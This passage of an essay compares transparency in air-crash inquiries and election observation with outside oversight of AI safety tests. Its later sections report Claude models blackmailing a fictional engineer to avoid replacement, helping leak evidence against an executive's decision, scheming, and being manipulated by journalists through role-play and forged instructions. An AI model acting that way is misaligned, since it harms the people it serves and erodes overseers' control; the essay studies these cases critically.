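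The NTSB bars the parties from speaking publicly about the investigation, but it informs the public itself. One of its five members travels with the team to a major accident and acts as the main spokesperson at the scene.

Congress passed the Aviation Disaster Family Assistance Act in 1996, after relatives of people killed in several crashes complained about how airlines and officials had treated them. The act requires the NTSB, as far as practicable, to brief families before it briefs the public, though families don't get much more information than reporters do. The agency must also tell families individually about its public hearings and meetings, which they may attend. They can ask questions at their own briefings but cannot examine the evidence or question witnesses at a hearing.

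In some major cases the NTSB holds a public hearing, where its staff and the parties question witnesses under oath. It also opens a public docket, an online file that typically includes the specialist groups' factual reports, photographs and interview transcripts. The Alaska Airlines hearing took place on 6 and 7 August 2024, and the docket contained thousands of pages, including interviews with workers at Boeing's factory. A reader could compare Lund's short account with what the workers had told investigators.

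The five members discussed the staff's draft report at an open meeting on 24 June 2025 and then voted. They blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight, and also criticised the FAA. Boeing was a party to the investigation and was still blamed, but one case cannot show how often a party's involvement softens a finding.

The docket never includes the cockpit audio. US law forbids the NTSB from releasing the recording and allows it to publish only the relevant parts of a transcript, normally at the hearing or when it opens most of the docket. Pilots are recorded on every flight, and they might speak less freely or resist recorders if they expected to hear themselves on the news. Families would also have to live with broadcasts of a relative's last words. But without the audio, outsiders cannot check the transcript. In the Alaska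 Airlines case, no audio of the accident survived because the recorder had taped over it before anyone switched it off.

### When several countries are involved

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international aviation, sets the rules for investigations that involve more than one country. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers from the companies concerned. The representatives can examine the wreckage, obtain documents, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join discussions of the cause.

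A country whose citizens died has much narrower rights. It may send an expert to visit the scene and follow the investigation's progress, but the expert is entitled only to facts the lead country has approved for public release.

| Who | What they can see | What they can make public |
|---|---|---|
| Party to an NTSB investigation | Evidence gathered with the NTSB's specialist groups | Nothing about the investigation before the final report, unless the NTSB agrees |
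| Accredited representative and advisers | Nearly all the evidence, and the draft report | Nothing without the lead country's consent, though their country's comments may appear with the final report |
| Expert from a country that lost citizens | The scene, approved facts and news of progress | Nothing without the lead country's consent |
| Families in the United States | Private briefings, then whatever the public sees | What they choose to repeat |
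| Reporters in the United States | Public briefings, hearings, the docket and open meetings | Everything they see there |

The lead country sends its draft final report to the other countries with accredited representatives, which normally have 60 days to comment. If the lead country rejects a comment, the country that made it can ask to have it appended to the report. This lets some of the insiders disagree in public. In December 2022 Ethiopia published its final report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX without the NTSB's latest comments, and the NTSB put them on its own website. Families and their governments' experts have no equivalent right.

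### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 bound for London crashed into a medical college hostel seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau led the inquiry.

According to the *Preliminary Report* (2025) by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, the NTSB's accredited representative arrived three days after the crash with a team from Boeing, the FAA and GE, which made the engines. The Bureau also notified Britain, Portugal and Canada, whose citizens had died. British officials visited the site, but the UK AAIB's *AAIB Update* (2025) explains that Britain had only "Expert" status and that India alone could release information. Boeing and GE were therefore entitled to more of the evidence than the governments of the foreign victims.

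The Indian government said very little at first, holding one press conference and taking no questions, according to Reuters' *India denies entry to UN aviation investigator in Air India crash probe* (2025). Searchers found the two flight recorders on 13 and 16 June, and safety experts asked why nobody had announced when or where investigators would read them. The preliminary report later explained that both recorders had burned and that the Bureau had needed an identical unit and cables from the NTSB. The equipment arrived on 23 June, and the Bureau downloaded the data from one recorder the next day, but the other was too badly damaged for the usual methods. A spokesperson could have said in June that the Bureau was waiting for equipment, without revealing anything about the cause.

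The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency behind Annex 13, then offered India one of its investigators as an observer. Reuters calls this unusual, because in earlier cases, such as the shooting down of a Malaysian airliner in 2014, ICAO had sent investigators only when a country asked for them. Two sources told Reuters that India had refused. India soon changed its mind, and Singh's *Air India crash probe* quotes an official who said the authorities were approaching the investigation "in a transparent manner".

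An observer of this kind is the closest thing to a witness in the investigation. The observer could tell ICAO whether the Bureau was following the rules, but India still controlled what the public learned. Although the offer made headlines, it gave the passengers' families no second account to compare with the official one.

### The preliminary report and the leaks

The Bureau published its preliminary report a month after the crash. Flight data showed that seconds after take-off the two fuel control switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and the engines lost power. The Bureau did not say who or what had moved the switches. In two sentences about the cockpit conversation, it reported that one pilot asked the other why he cut off the fuel and the other replied that he did not. It named neither speaker and gave no transcript.

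The report also contained evidence that might suggest a different cause. In 2018 the FAA had issued a bulletin about switches of similar design, after airlines found some on Boeing 737s with the locking feature disengaged. The FAA did not consider this unsafe enough to order repairs, and Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections because they were optional.

People drew opposite conclusions from the 15-page preliminary report. Mishra (2025) wrote the next day that there was currently no evidence of pilot error and that some media, especially abroad, had been pushing that account. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with American officials' early assessment, that the cockpit recording suggested the captain had turned the switches off. The Bureau condemned selective and unverified reporting, and the head of the NTSB called the recent coverage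 premature and speculative. In August India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) repeated that the report contained no conclusion.

The leak shows a weakness in the rule that only the investigators may speak. The NTSB could punish Boeing because Lund spoke under her own name. An anonymous source risks much less and can describe a recording that nobody else may quote.

The Bureau had also made speculation more likely by publishing a paraphrase of the pilots' conversation, which gave readers a reason to suspect one of them without enough information to judge the suspicion. If the Bureau had left the conversation out, critics could have accused it of hiding the most important evidence. But if investigators decide to release part of a protected recording, a transcript that identifies the speakers would be fairer to both pilots than a two-sentence paraphrase that doesn't. If investigators cannot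 yet identify the speakers, they should say so.

### What pilots and families asked for

An Indian pilots' association asked to join the investigation as an observer. The Bureau had pilots helping it, including some qualified on the 787, but it had chosen them itself. In the United States, a pilots' union would normally have been a party with its own representatives.

The captain's 91-year-old father, Pushkaraj Sabharwal, and the Federation of Indian Pilots asked India's Supreme Court for a court-supervised inquiry led by a retired judge, as The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026) recounts. The court told the father that his son was not to blame and that he should not carry that burden. It did not immediately replace the investigators.

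The Bureau told the court in a sworn statement that Indian law placed an "absolute statutory prohibition" on disclosing the cockpit recordings to the public or to any outside committee. It argued that releasing protected material, which includes witness statements and medical records, could damage this investigation and future ones. The petitioners replied that nobody could trust the investigation without independent access to the recording.

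A general right to the audio would weaken a protection that pilots everywhere rely on, but the Bureau's position meant that only its own staff and the other official participants could confirm what the recording contained. A judge or a pilot from outside the Bureau could have listened under a duty of secrecy and reported only whether the published paraphrase was fair, just as the public warning about AstraZeneca's figures revealed no trial data. The Bureau, however, reads Indian law as not allowing an outsider to listen in this way.

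The court case had some effect. At a hearing in July 2026, the government's lawyer said investigators had run four simulation tests that one of the petitioners had requested. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) adds that the pilots' federation could send its views to the Bureau, which would address them if it thought this necessary. The lawyer also promised to give the judges the draft final report in a sealed cover, which would let them read it without making it public.

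Other critics questioned the investigators' independence. In *AI 171 Crash*, an interviewee told Zore (2026) that many people felt the Bureau was under pressure not to implicate Boeing or GE, because doing so could lead to American job losses. This is evidence that people distrusted the Bureau, not that it was pressured. Gajara, in *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data*, reports that the Foundation for Aviation Safety, an American campaign group, accused the Bureau in September 2026 of withholding maintenance records and flight data. The Bureau replied that its team was examining documents the group had shared through a British expert.

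The final report was repeatedly delayed, although Annex 13 calls for one within a year if possible. Gajara reports in *AI-171 Crash* that, as the first anniversary approached, the Bureau planned an interim report instead, which a pilots' body opposed because it feared more confusion. According to Chitra in *FPJ Exclusive*, the British, American and European agencies had reportedly not received a draft. In *Final report on Ahmedabad plane crash will be ready*, Lalitha (2026) cites a source who blamed the delay on heavy criticism of the preliminary report. The New Indian Express' *AI171 crash* (2026) reports that on the anniversary the aviation minister promised a "thorough and objective determination" of the cause, while families were still waiting for answers.

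The Bureau did not publish its report in October. On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages and asked for two or three more weeks (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*). By then the Bureau had prepared a transcript of the cockpit recording and carried out a "psychological autopsy", a study of a dead person's state of mind. The petitioners complained about the repeated delays, but the judges decided to wait for the report before proceeding (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*).

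### Silence with an end date

In the American system, one body speaks for everyone during the investigation and releases only verified facts. Afterwards it publishes nearly everything except the cockpit audio, so that outsiders can check its reasoning. The early silence is easier to accept because people can expect to see the evidence later, and because regular briefings show that work is going on. In the Air India case, the authorities demanded silence but gave few briefings, and 17 months after the crash they had still not published the full evidence.

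India is not unusual in this. An executive of the airlines' trade association said in *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (Lampert, 2026) that countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under the international rules, and that he saw no sign of improvement. China has yet to publish a final report on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern airliner. Hassan Shahidi, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, said the usual reason is a shortage of qualified investigators, but that some cases are sensitive because someone may have brought the aircraft down on purpose. Rumours do the most harm to a dead pilot's family in these cases.

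A witness to an AI safety test, or to an inquiry into an AI incident, could reasonably agree to stay silent for a time on similar terms. The agreement should be made before anyone knows whether the records are embarrassing, and it should set the date when the silence ends and list the records that will then become public. It should let the witness publish if the host misses the date. Annex 13 sets a deadline, but ICAO cannot publish a report that a government has not finished or does not want to release.

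## Election observers and what their presence changes

None of the cases so far shows whether people behave better because someone is watching, since nobody could repeat a bomb test or an accident inquiry without the witnesses. Elections allow that comparison because voting takes place at thousands of polling stations on the same day and observers can visit only some of them. If they choose the stations at random, any difference between visited and unvisited stations that is too large to be chance is caused by the observers. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* (2018), which covers a nationwide trial in Uganda, reports that observer missions rarely make this comparison themselves, so most of the evidence comes from academic researchers.

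Some observers come from abroad, sent by bodies such as the European Union or the Carter Center, an American foundation. Others belong to local civic groups. At a polling station, observers act as witnesses. They watch and fill in a checklist, and usually may not interfere. Their organisation then acts as an evaluator and publishes an assessment of the whole election.

### Armenia and after

Armenia held six elections between independence in 1991 and the presidential election of 2003, and outsiders considered none of them democratic. In 2003 the incumbent, Robert Kocharian, was the candidate best placed to cheat. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body to which Armenia belongs, assigned its observers to polling stations without regard to how people there were likely to vote, so the choice of stations was close to random. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer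 Effect in International Politics*, found that Kocharian's first-round vote share was about six percentage points lower at the stations observers visited than at other stations. Officially he finished just short of the majority he needed to win outright, so the observers may have forced the second round, which he won.

An observer team typically visits ten to twenty stations in a day, so most visits are short. The presence of observers evidently reduces fraud but does not end it, since observers report that people stuff ballot boxes in front of them.

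In 2004 Hyde worked with the Carter Center to assign observers at random in Indonesia, where few people expected cheating. This time the incumbent, who lost the election, did better at the stations observers visited. Hyde attributes this to officials following the rules more closely when foreigners were present. Observers can therefore change how honest officials behave too, sometimes in ways nobody predicted.

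Observers do not always have a large effect. *Election observer effects* describes an experiment in Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, in which researchers assigned 768 observers at random to polling stations in 21 cities. The observers made only a small difference to turnout and to the ruling party's vote. But in Moscow, at the same election, Enikolopov and colleagues placed observers at random in 156 stations and found the ruling party's share about 11 percentage points lower there. The effect of the same kind of observer may vary widely between cities, depending on how and when the cheating takes place.

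### Where the fraud went

A party that sees an observer at one place can cheat at another. Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities*, set out to measure this shift during voter registration for Ghana's 2008 election. The Electoral Commission expected 800,000 new voters and registered nearly two million. Some had lost their voter cards and registered again by mistake, but the two main parties also accused each other of driving supporters to registration centres to sign up illegally. Anyone registered in more than one place could vote more than once.

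Ichino and Schündeln worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups and held two lotteries. The first picked 13 constituencies to receive observers and 26 to receive none. The second picked about a quarter of the electoral areas within those 13. Observers arrived unannounced, stayed an hour or two, and came back later for up to a full day. Because of the second lottery, chance determined which unobserved areas had observed neighbours, so the researchers could detect displacement into neighbouring areas.

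Within the 13 constituencies, the number of registered voters grew by 3.5 percentage points less in areas with an observer than in areas without one. But growth was 2.7 points higher for each observed area within five kilometres. When Ichino and Schündeln left nearby observed areas out of the analysis, the estimated effect of an observer shrank to 1.6 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. A researcher who ignored displacement might have concluded that the observers made no difference.

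Observers pushed only part of the cheating into neighboring areas. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the 13 constituencies would have had about 4,600 more registrations without the observers. They also considered whether observers had reduced registrations by making officials stricter with honest voters, but two findings count against this. In a later survey, officials reported asking for identification about as often in areas that had had an observer (60%) as in areas that had not (56%), and stricter officials could not explain the extra registrations in neighboring areas.

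Hanson, in *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, mentions past reports of turnout above 100%. Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2017), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, studied polling day in Ghana's 2012 election. They found less fraud and less violence at stations with observers, but activists shifted both to stations without them. Activists used their local networks to shift fraud in areas that one party dominated. In competitive areas they shifted violence, which takes less organisation. By the team's early estimate, an unobserved station near an observed one was 75% more likely to have fraud than an unobserved station with no observers nearby.

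Fraud can move to polling stations without observers. This displacement weakens the observers' effect. It also distorts their reports, because they see the cleaner stations and may declare the whole election sound.

### A letter instead of an observer

An observer at a polling station cannot prevent fraud that happens after the count. In Afghanistan's parliamentary election of September 2010, staff at each polling centre counted the votes, wrote the totals on forms and posted copies on the outside wall. Other copies went in a sealed bag to a provincial office and then to Kabul, where officials combined the totals. The ballots stayed behind, so a corrupt official could change the totals by altering only the form.

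Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, had field staff photograph the posted forms the morning after the vote and compared them with the official figures published about a month later. The numbers should have been identical, but they differed on nearly four out of five of the forms that could be compared.

The researchers then tested whether announcing the photographs would deter fraud. On election day they delivered letters to the managers of 238 polling centres, chosen at random from 471. The letter explained that someone would photograph the forms the next day to look for changes. Nobody stayed to watch. Candidates' agents stole or damaged election materials at 8.1% of the centres that got the letter and 18.9% of those that did not. Votes for politically powerful candidates fell from about 21 per polling station to about 15.

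The direct evidence on altered forms is weaker. Field staff could photograph forms at only 20% of the stations in centres with the letter and 15% of the stations in other centres, because elsewhere officials had not posted the forms or someone had taken them down. Callen and Long estimate that the letter prevented changes of between 9 and 17 votes for each candidate with ties to the provincial official in charge, but the lower figure could be due to chance. To keep their staff safe, Callen and Long chose only polling centres in the most secure parts of provincial capitals.

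The Afghan evidence on displacement is unsettled. In an earlier draft, Callen and Long reported that strong candidates had moved their fraud elsewhere and weak ones had moved it to another time. In the published article, a letter to another centre within a kilometre was associated with a further drop of about seven votes, the opposite of the Ghanaian pattern. One possible reason is that officials who received a letter could not tell which other centres the researchers had picked, so they did not know where fraud would go unwatched.

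The photographs recorded the vote totals before the forms reached people with a motive to change them. J-PAL's *Election Fraud and Government Legitimacy in Afghanistan* describes the method as probably cheaper and easier to expand than sending observers, since almost anyone with a camera phone can take the photographs. But a photograph of the form cannot show whether the ballots in the box were genuine.

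### Whether observers raise confidence

Observers could make an election cleaner without increasing public confidence in it, or the reverse. Brancati (2014, *Building Confidence in Elections*) gave some people in Kosovo more information than others about what monitors do, around the local elections of 2009 and 2010. Those given more information thought the elections were more free and fair and believed the monitors had helped, but they were no more likely to vote. The experiment changed only what people knew, so it shows that hearing about monitors can reassure people regardless of what the monitors achieve.

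The reassurance may also fade. According to the politics site Good Authority, an earlier version of Brancati's paper reported that people considered the monitors less helpful after the elections than before. This was probably because they did not know how much fraud the monitors had caught or prevented.

Bush and Prather (2017), in *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility*, tested whether observers' verdicts affect how credible people find an election. In the week after Tunisia's parliamentary election of October 2014, interviewers read favourable findings from observers' reports to one group and critical findings to another, and told a third group nothing about observers. All the findings were true. On a credibility scale from 1 to 4, people who heard favourable findings rated the election about 0.1 points higher than people who heard critical ones.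 Neither group differed reliably from people who had heard nothing. By comparison, voters for the winning party rated the election about 0.5 points higher than everyone else.

Critical findings did have a strong effect on voters for Ennahda, the main losing party, lowering the rating by 0.38 points. Favourable findings did not reliably raise it among winners, losers or people who had not voted. The 0.38-point estimate is uncertain because Ennahda voters were only a fraction of a sample of fewer than a thousand. Most Tunisians already thought the election credible, which left little room for favourable findings to improve their opinion.

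It made no difference whether the interviewer described the observers as American or Tunisian. EGAP's *Election Observers and Perceptions of Electoral Credibility* summarises a second survey, in which Bush and Prather asked 1,107 people about observers from five places. Tunisians gave observers from the Arab League the most credit, and did not rate Tunisian observers notably above American ones. The survey measured how capable and unbiased people thought the observers were, not how well the observers worked.

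A newer study found a much larger effect. Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, asked about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. Without an observer report, they rated its integrity at 5.1 out of 10 on average. Reading that the African Union or the European Union had concluded that the election was not free and fair lowered the rating by about two points among supporters of both main coalitions. The effect of a real report would probably be smaller, because the verdict was blunter than in Tunisia and people had no experience of the imaginary election to weigh against it.

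Özkaraca and Pratt also tested two ways a government might respond to critical observers. In one, the president called them biased, and in the other, he cited a favourable report from a friendlier organisation. Researchers call organisations that routinely approve doubtful elections "zombie" monitors, and by 2020 these monitors were observing about as many elections as the serious missions. Neither response restored the Kenyans' confidence overall, but both partly worked on about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials who considered the same dispute in a simulated government meeting. An AI company could likewise respond to a critical evaluator by citing a more agreeable one, and officials far from the events may be easier to persuade than the public.

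People may find a signature on a particular record more convincing than a general verdict. *When Do Voters See Fraud* reports an experiment in Malawi and Kenya in which voters considered a polling station's count more reliable when a party agent, an election official or a non-partisan observer had also signed the sheet. This was true whichever party the voters supported.

### Kenya, 2017

Kenya held a presidential election on 8 August 2017. Two days later, while officials were still collecting and checking the results, the main foreign observer missions praised the voting and counting at polling stations. They generally added that the process was not over, but their praise got more attention. John Kerry, a former US secretary of state who co-led the Carter Center's mission, expressed confidence in the electoral commission's system and urged the losers to take any complaints to court.

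On 1 September 2017, Kenya's Supreme Court annulled President Uhuru Kenyatta's victory. The majority objected mainly to how the electoral commission had sent and checked the results from polling stations. The commission had also not fully obeyed an order to open its computer servers. Özkaraca and Pratt point out that no African court had overturned a presidential election before. Opposition leaders criticized the observers as well as the commission.

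The observers had described fairly accurately what they saw, but they wrongly let people treat their judgement of the voting as a judgement of the whole election. The stage that went wrong was still under way, and they could see little of it. They also had a reason to be reassuring, since more than a thousand people had died in violence after the disputed 2007 election. Bush and Prather note that missions sometimes soften their reports for fear of provoking unrest.

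Reassuring the public may do more damage than saying nothing if events then contradict the reassurance. Before Kenya's 2013 election, the electoral commission sent voters text messages encouraging them to take part. Marx, Pons and Suri (2017), in *Voter Mobilization and Trust in Electoral Institutions*, found that the messages raised turnout but lowered trust in electoral institutions afterwards, especially among people on the losing side. They suspect trust fell because the commission had promised an orderly election and failed to deliver one.

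Observers can also raise the alarm too soon. In 2019 the Organization of American States alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's vote count. The allegation helped drive President Evo Morales from office, but later analyses questioned the evidence for it.

Observer organisations began correcting the weaknesses of short visits long before 2017. Serious missions now send some observers weeks before the vote to study the campaign, the media and the election authority, and keep them there through the count and the complaints. The OSCE and the European Union publish handbooks on how their observers work. In 2005 the main organisations endorsed a joint Declaration of Principles, under which missions should not take money from the government whose election they observe, and that government should let them examine election technology without signing confidentiality agreements. Few outside evaluators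 of AI models work on such terms.

Many local groups also run a parallel count, a method that dates from the 1980s. Observers at a random sample of polling stations report the totals they saw, and the organisers use those totals to estimate the national result within a known margin of error. A Kenyan group did this in 2017 and put Kenyatta at about 54%, almost exactly his official share. Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the election anyway, because a correct total does not show that the electoral commission followed the law.

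### When the company knows which test is watched

Nobody has yet assigned witnesses to AI safety tests at random, so their effect on a company's conduct can only be inferred. The most important difference from elections is advance notice. Election observers keep their routes secret, partly for their own safety and partly so that parties cannot cheat only at the stations observers will not visit. A company that invites a witness knows which test the witness will see, probably weeks ahead.

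Moving a test is also much easier than moving voters, for which Ghana's party agents needed vans and a nearby registration centre. A company could run an awkward test a week before the witness's visit, or label it exploratory and leave it out of the official count. This need not be dishonest, since most people would rather show a visitor the test that is working well. Either way, the visit is likely to improve the watched test, and the witness learns little about the others.

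A lottery would help. The company could list its planned tests and let the witness draw one on the morning of the visit, or choose finished runs to examine. If several companies took part, researchers could compare how many flagged transcripts staff had read in watched and unwatched tests. They would also need some model releases with no witness, like the 26 constituencies without observers in Ghana, to see whether problems had merely moved to the unwatched tests. But Ichino and Schündeln had 868 electoral areas to compare, and companies release only a few major models a year, so a modest effect might take a long time to detect.

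The Afghan method should transfer better, because it doesn't require an observer in the room. A company could deposit its log of test runs and scores with an outside body before staff start writing the system card. The outside body would later compare a random sample of entries with what the company published, and staff would not know in advance which entries it would check. The method would have the same weakness as in Afghanistan, where most of the forms were missing. The outside body can't check a run that was never logged, so the log does not fully replace a witness.

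Afghan officials also had reason to fear discovery. A complaints commission cancelled about a quarter of the ballots in that election, and 30 seats changed hands. A warning that someone would compare a company's log with its system card might have much less effect if nobody could act on a mismatch.

Tunisia's experience suggests that a favourable report from a witness will do little to win over the public. A critical report is more likely to change minds, so some companies may prefer not to invite a witness. A witness who does attend should avoid the mistake made in Kenya and comment only on finished stages. On the day of a test, the witness might report that the runs took place as planned and that the company had not yet scored the transcripts or decided whether to release the model.

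## Reporters at AI safety tests and what reaches the public

Most people learn about AI safety tests from the news, just as most voters learn what election observers found. AI companies have let a few reporters watch or take part in tests, on terms that varied widely.

### Four stories about Anthropic

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal profiled the team in Sam Schechner's *Their Job Is to Push Computers Toward AI Doom*. The article opens in a San Francisco conference room, where a staff member launches about a thousand copies of a model with instructions to hack into computers or websites. He follows one copy as it looks for a weakness, and within minutes it reports success.

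This scene shows readers what such a test looks like and how fast it goes. But one copy in a thousand is a tiny sample, and a model's report of success does not prove that it succeeded. A visitor has to rely on the staff for the other results and for the judgement of how dangerous they show the model to be.

In 2026 TIME described a more serious episode, which no reporter saw. According to a summary by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, five members of the team were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, in February 2025 when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic was about to release, could help terrorists make biological weapons. The five hurried to their hotel room, turned a bed on its side to use as a desk and studied the data for hours, but could not tell whether the model was safe. Logan Graham, who leads the team, recalled it as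 "a fun and interesting day". Anthropic held up the release for ten days.

Part of this story was already public. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as 'Ethical' AI Alternative* (2025) describes the message that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received about the scare. Days later, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been on sale for three months, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had anticipated stricter safeguards around the time it launched the model.

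These accounts appear to rest on what people at the company remembered or chose to tell. They may be accurate, but they also show Anthropic putting safety ahead of speed, which is how the company wants people to see it. A reporter who had stayed with the team for those ten days could have recorded who thought the model was unsafe and what changed their minds.

The Journal's newsroom had closer access to a much less dangerous test in November 2025. Anthropic asked whether the paper's journalists would like to be the first outsiders to try a vending machine run by Claude, Joanna Stern explains in an article republished by To Vima. Andon Labs, a startup working with Anthropic, built the system. The model, nicknamed Claudius, ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while Stern stocked the shelves. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase,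 according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

Nearly 70 journalists then tried to trick Claudius. One sent more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet machine from 1962, until it agreed to give everything away for a day. Another accused it of breaking an invented company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, after which prices dropped to zero again. Claudius also bought and gave away a PlayStation and a live fish, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Anthropic replaced it with a newer model and added a second AI as its boss. The first reporter forged board minutes suspending the boss's powers, and soon everything was free again.

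The journalists were participants rather than witnesses, and they saw nearly everything that mattered. They wrote the messages and handled the goods, and Stern could read the private chat between the two AIs. Afterwards, Graham said that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones customers use, and Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that it had lost track of its instructions as the conversation grew. The journalists could not check either explanation. Stern mentions no limits on what she could publish.

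Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) came out on the same day as her article. The company reported that its own shops, after a poor start, had largely stopped having weeks that lost money. It had gone to the Journal partly because its staff were tiring of trying to fool Claudius, and it wanted a hostile setting that it did not control. Readers could compare the company's encouraging figures with an account by people who had set out to break the same kind of system. The public gets less than that from most AI tests, although a comic failure involving snacks was easy for Anthropic to share.

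The fourth story, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *'This is AI out of control'* (2026), did not require reporters to be invited. It draws on a 14,000-word post that Anthropic published in July 2026 about simulations in which its models disobeyed people, and on the transcripts. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant inside a fictional Anthropic and found signs that a new model had failed a safety test. The chief executive told it that he had reviewed the evidence and would release the model anyway. Claude replied that the decision was his. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it helped a junior employee leak the evidence.

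The fictional chief executive was called Dario Amodei. The name appeared only in the transcripts, not in Anthropic's post. The omission may have been innocent, but readers would have wanted to know, and the company had an obvious reason to leave it out. Anthropic did not respond to the Bureau's request for comment before publication. The reporter had not watched a test and had no special access, but she found a detail that a visitor watching a different run could easily have missed.

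### Embargoes

Reporters who cover a new product often work under an embargo, getting information early and agreeing not to publish it before a set time. TIME's interview with Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, appeared on 22 May 2025, the day the company launched Claude Opus 4. In it, Kaplan said the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on making biological weapons (Perrigo, 2025). The timing suggests that he spoke to the magazine before the launch, under an embargo or a similar agreement.

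An embargo can improve reporting by giving a reporter time to read a long system card and call an outside expert. Reporters who had to file from Bikini within hours did not have that time. But the company decides who gets the early information, and a reporter who breaks the agreement may not get any next time. If only favoured outlets have had time to read the card, their version reaches the public first.

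An embargo controls when a story appears but not what it is about. Kaplan had talked about biological weapons, but by the next day many headlines were about blackmail.

### The blackmail test

The system card for Claude Opus 4 was 120 pages long. One short section described a test in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. Some emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and others that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) explains that the testers had left the model only two real options, accepting its replacement or trying blackmail.

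The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. PC Gamer adds that the rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system did not share the model's values.

Anthropic reported this result openly under the heading "Opportunistic blackmail", writing that the model "will often attempt to blackmail the engineer". The programmer Simon Willison called the document "so much fun" on his blog. But Anthropic also wrote that the model generally preferred ethical ways of preserving itself and took "extremely harmful actions" only when it had none. In another passage, which Quartz quotes, the company said that every version it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself. A careful reader can infer from "can be made to" that the testers had to work for the result.

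Most of this context was missing from the headlines. Fortune's headline on Nolan's article said that the model had threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down, so someone who read no further could have believed the engineer was real. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) has a more careful headline, since a test of this kind can show an ability. The 84% figure applies only to a scenario that Anthropic had designed to provoke blackmail, but in PC Gamer's headline it looked like a measure of how often Claude blackmails people.

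The articles were much better than their headlines. Nolan used the word "fictional" immediately and later called the test "highly contrived". Two other findings were less memorable than the test's story of an affair. Nolan's article covered one that arguably mattered more to anyone judging the company's conduct. Outside testers at Apollo Research had advised Anthropic not to release an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too much. The other finding was that early versions had helped with requests such as planning terrorist attacks, which Anthropic said it had largely fixed by restoring training data that someone had accidentally left out.

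### The follow-up and the critics

A month later Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), led by Aengus Lynch. Willison notes that the company tested 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

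This answered the possible objection that Claude was an oddity, but not the objection that the scenario was contrived, because all the models faced much the same one. The sponsor at Old Dalby had chosen a collision that its flask was almost certain to survive, whereas Anthropic's testers had built a situation in which a model was likely to fail. Researchers at UK AISI made a broader criticism that summer in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with claims in the 1970s that apes had learned sign language. Those claims had relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on controlled comparisons.

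Lynch and his colleagues conceded much of this. They wrote that they had deliberately limited the models' options and placed the important clues unusually close together. They also knew of no such case in real use. They argued that a safety test should find out what a model might do before it harms someone, much as engineers load a beam until it breaks. That is a good reason to run the test, but reports of the 84% figure still need to describe the scenario.

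Some evidence also suggested that the models were not merely playing along with an obvious fiction. When Claude Opus 4 wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55% of those runs, compared with 7% when it wrote that it might be in a test. This result is worrying but not conclusive, because what a model writes may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The argument resumed in July 2026 over the simulation of the leak, which Lynch also led. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, and that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to call AI dangerous. Lynch argued that even well-meant disobedience is "AI out of control" and asked who would be accountable for it. They were partly addressing different questions, since Shenk doubted that the result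 predicted behaviour in a real workplace and Lynch was concerned with what it would mean if it did. If Anthropic has an incentive to exaggerate, that is a reason to check the transcripts, but the result could still be true.

By then Anthropic had made progress on the original problem. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues reported that training an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training it instead on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but not its behaviour in separate audits. A low blackmail score could therefore mean that a model has become more trustworthy, or only that it has learned how to behave in this kind of story. Newer models are better at recognising tests, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

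It is hard to say how much the publicity contributed to these improvements, because Anthropic had found and published the problem itself. The public could learn from the headlines that something was wrong, but could not use them to check whether the company had fixed it.

### In the room or in the transcripts

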